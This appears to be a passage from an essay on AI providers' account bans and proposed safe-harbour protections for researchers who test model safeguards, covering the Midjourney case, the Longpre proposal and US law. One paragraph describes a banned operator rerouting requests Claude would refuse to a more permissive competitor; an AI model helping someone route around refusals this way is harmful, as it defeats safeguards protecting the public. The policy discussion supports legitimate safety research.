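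A ban also doesn't show that the misuse ended. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026 and told other AI companies and the authorities. The operator was back within days, and he had changed the platform so that a more permissive competitor received the requests Claude would refuse. A would-be attacker working alone is probably less persistent than a commercial reseller, but he needs only one working account.

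### Safety researchers who break the rules

Outsiders can test a safeguard most usefully by trying to get past it, but the terms forbid this. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened a new account. Researchers who depend on their accounts have reason not to do similar work or publish it.

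In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a safe harbour for researchers who test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Companies would make a legal commitment not to sue these researchers and a technical commitment not to close their accounts for this work. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Providers would give up very little by making the legal commitment, since they hardly ever sue users. The technical commitment is more valuable to researchers but harder to make, because a person planning an attack can also claim to be a researcher. To address this, the proposal would let universities vouch for researchers or give people an independent appeal after a suspension.

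Companies have only partly adopted the proposal. When it came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta already offered some legal protection for conventional security research, such as finding software bugs. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Cohere's terms allowed stress testing if the tester disclosed the results properly. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that companies can adopt. No leading provider appears to have made a general promise not to close the accounts of good-faith safety researchers.

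US law gives researchers little help when providers close their accounts. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the copyright statute's ban on circumvention, partly because the researchers' main obstacles were providers' account bans and terms, which an exemption wouldn't remove. A federal charging policy protects good-faith security researchers from prosecution under the computer-fraud statute, but it doesn't require providers to restore closed accounts.

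Providers prefer programs in which they choose the researchers. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. That is reasonable for information about pathogens, where one mistake could do great harm. But the company then decides who may test its safeguards, and researchers who need its approval have a reason to soften their findings. A promise not to ban researchers who test less dangerous behavior, such as bias or false medical advice, would carry much less risk.
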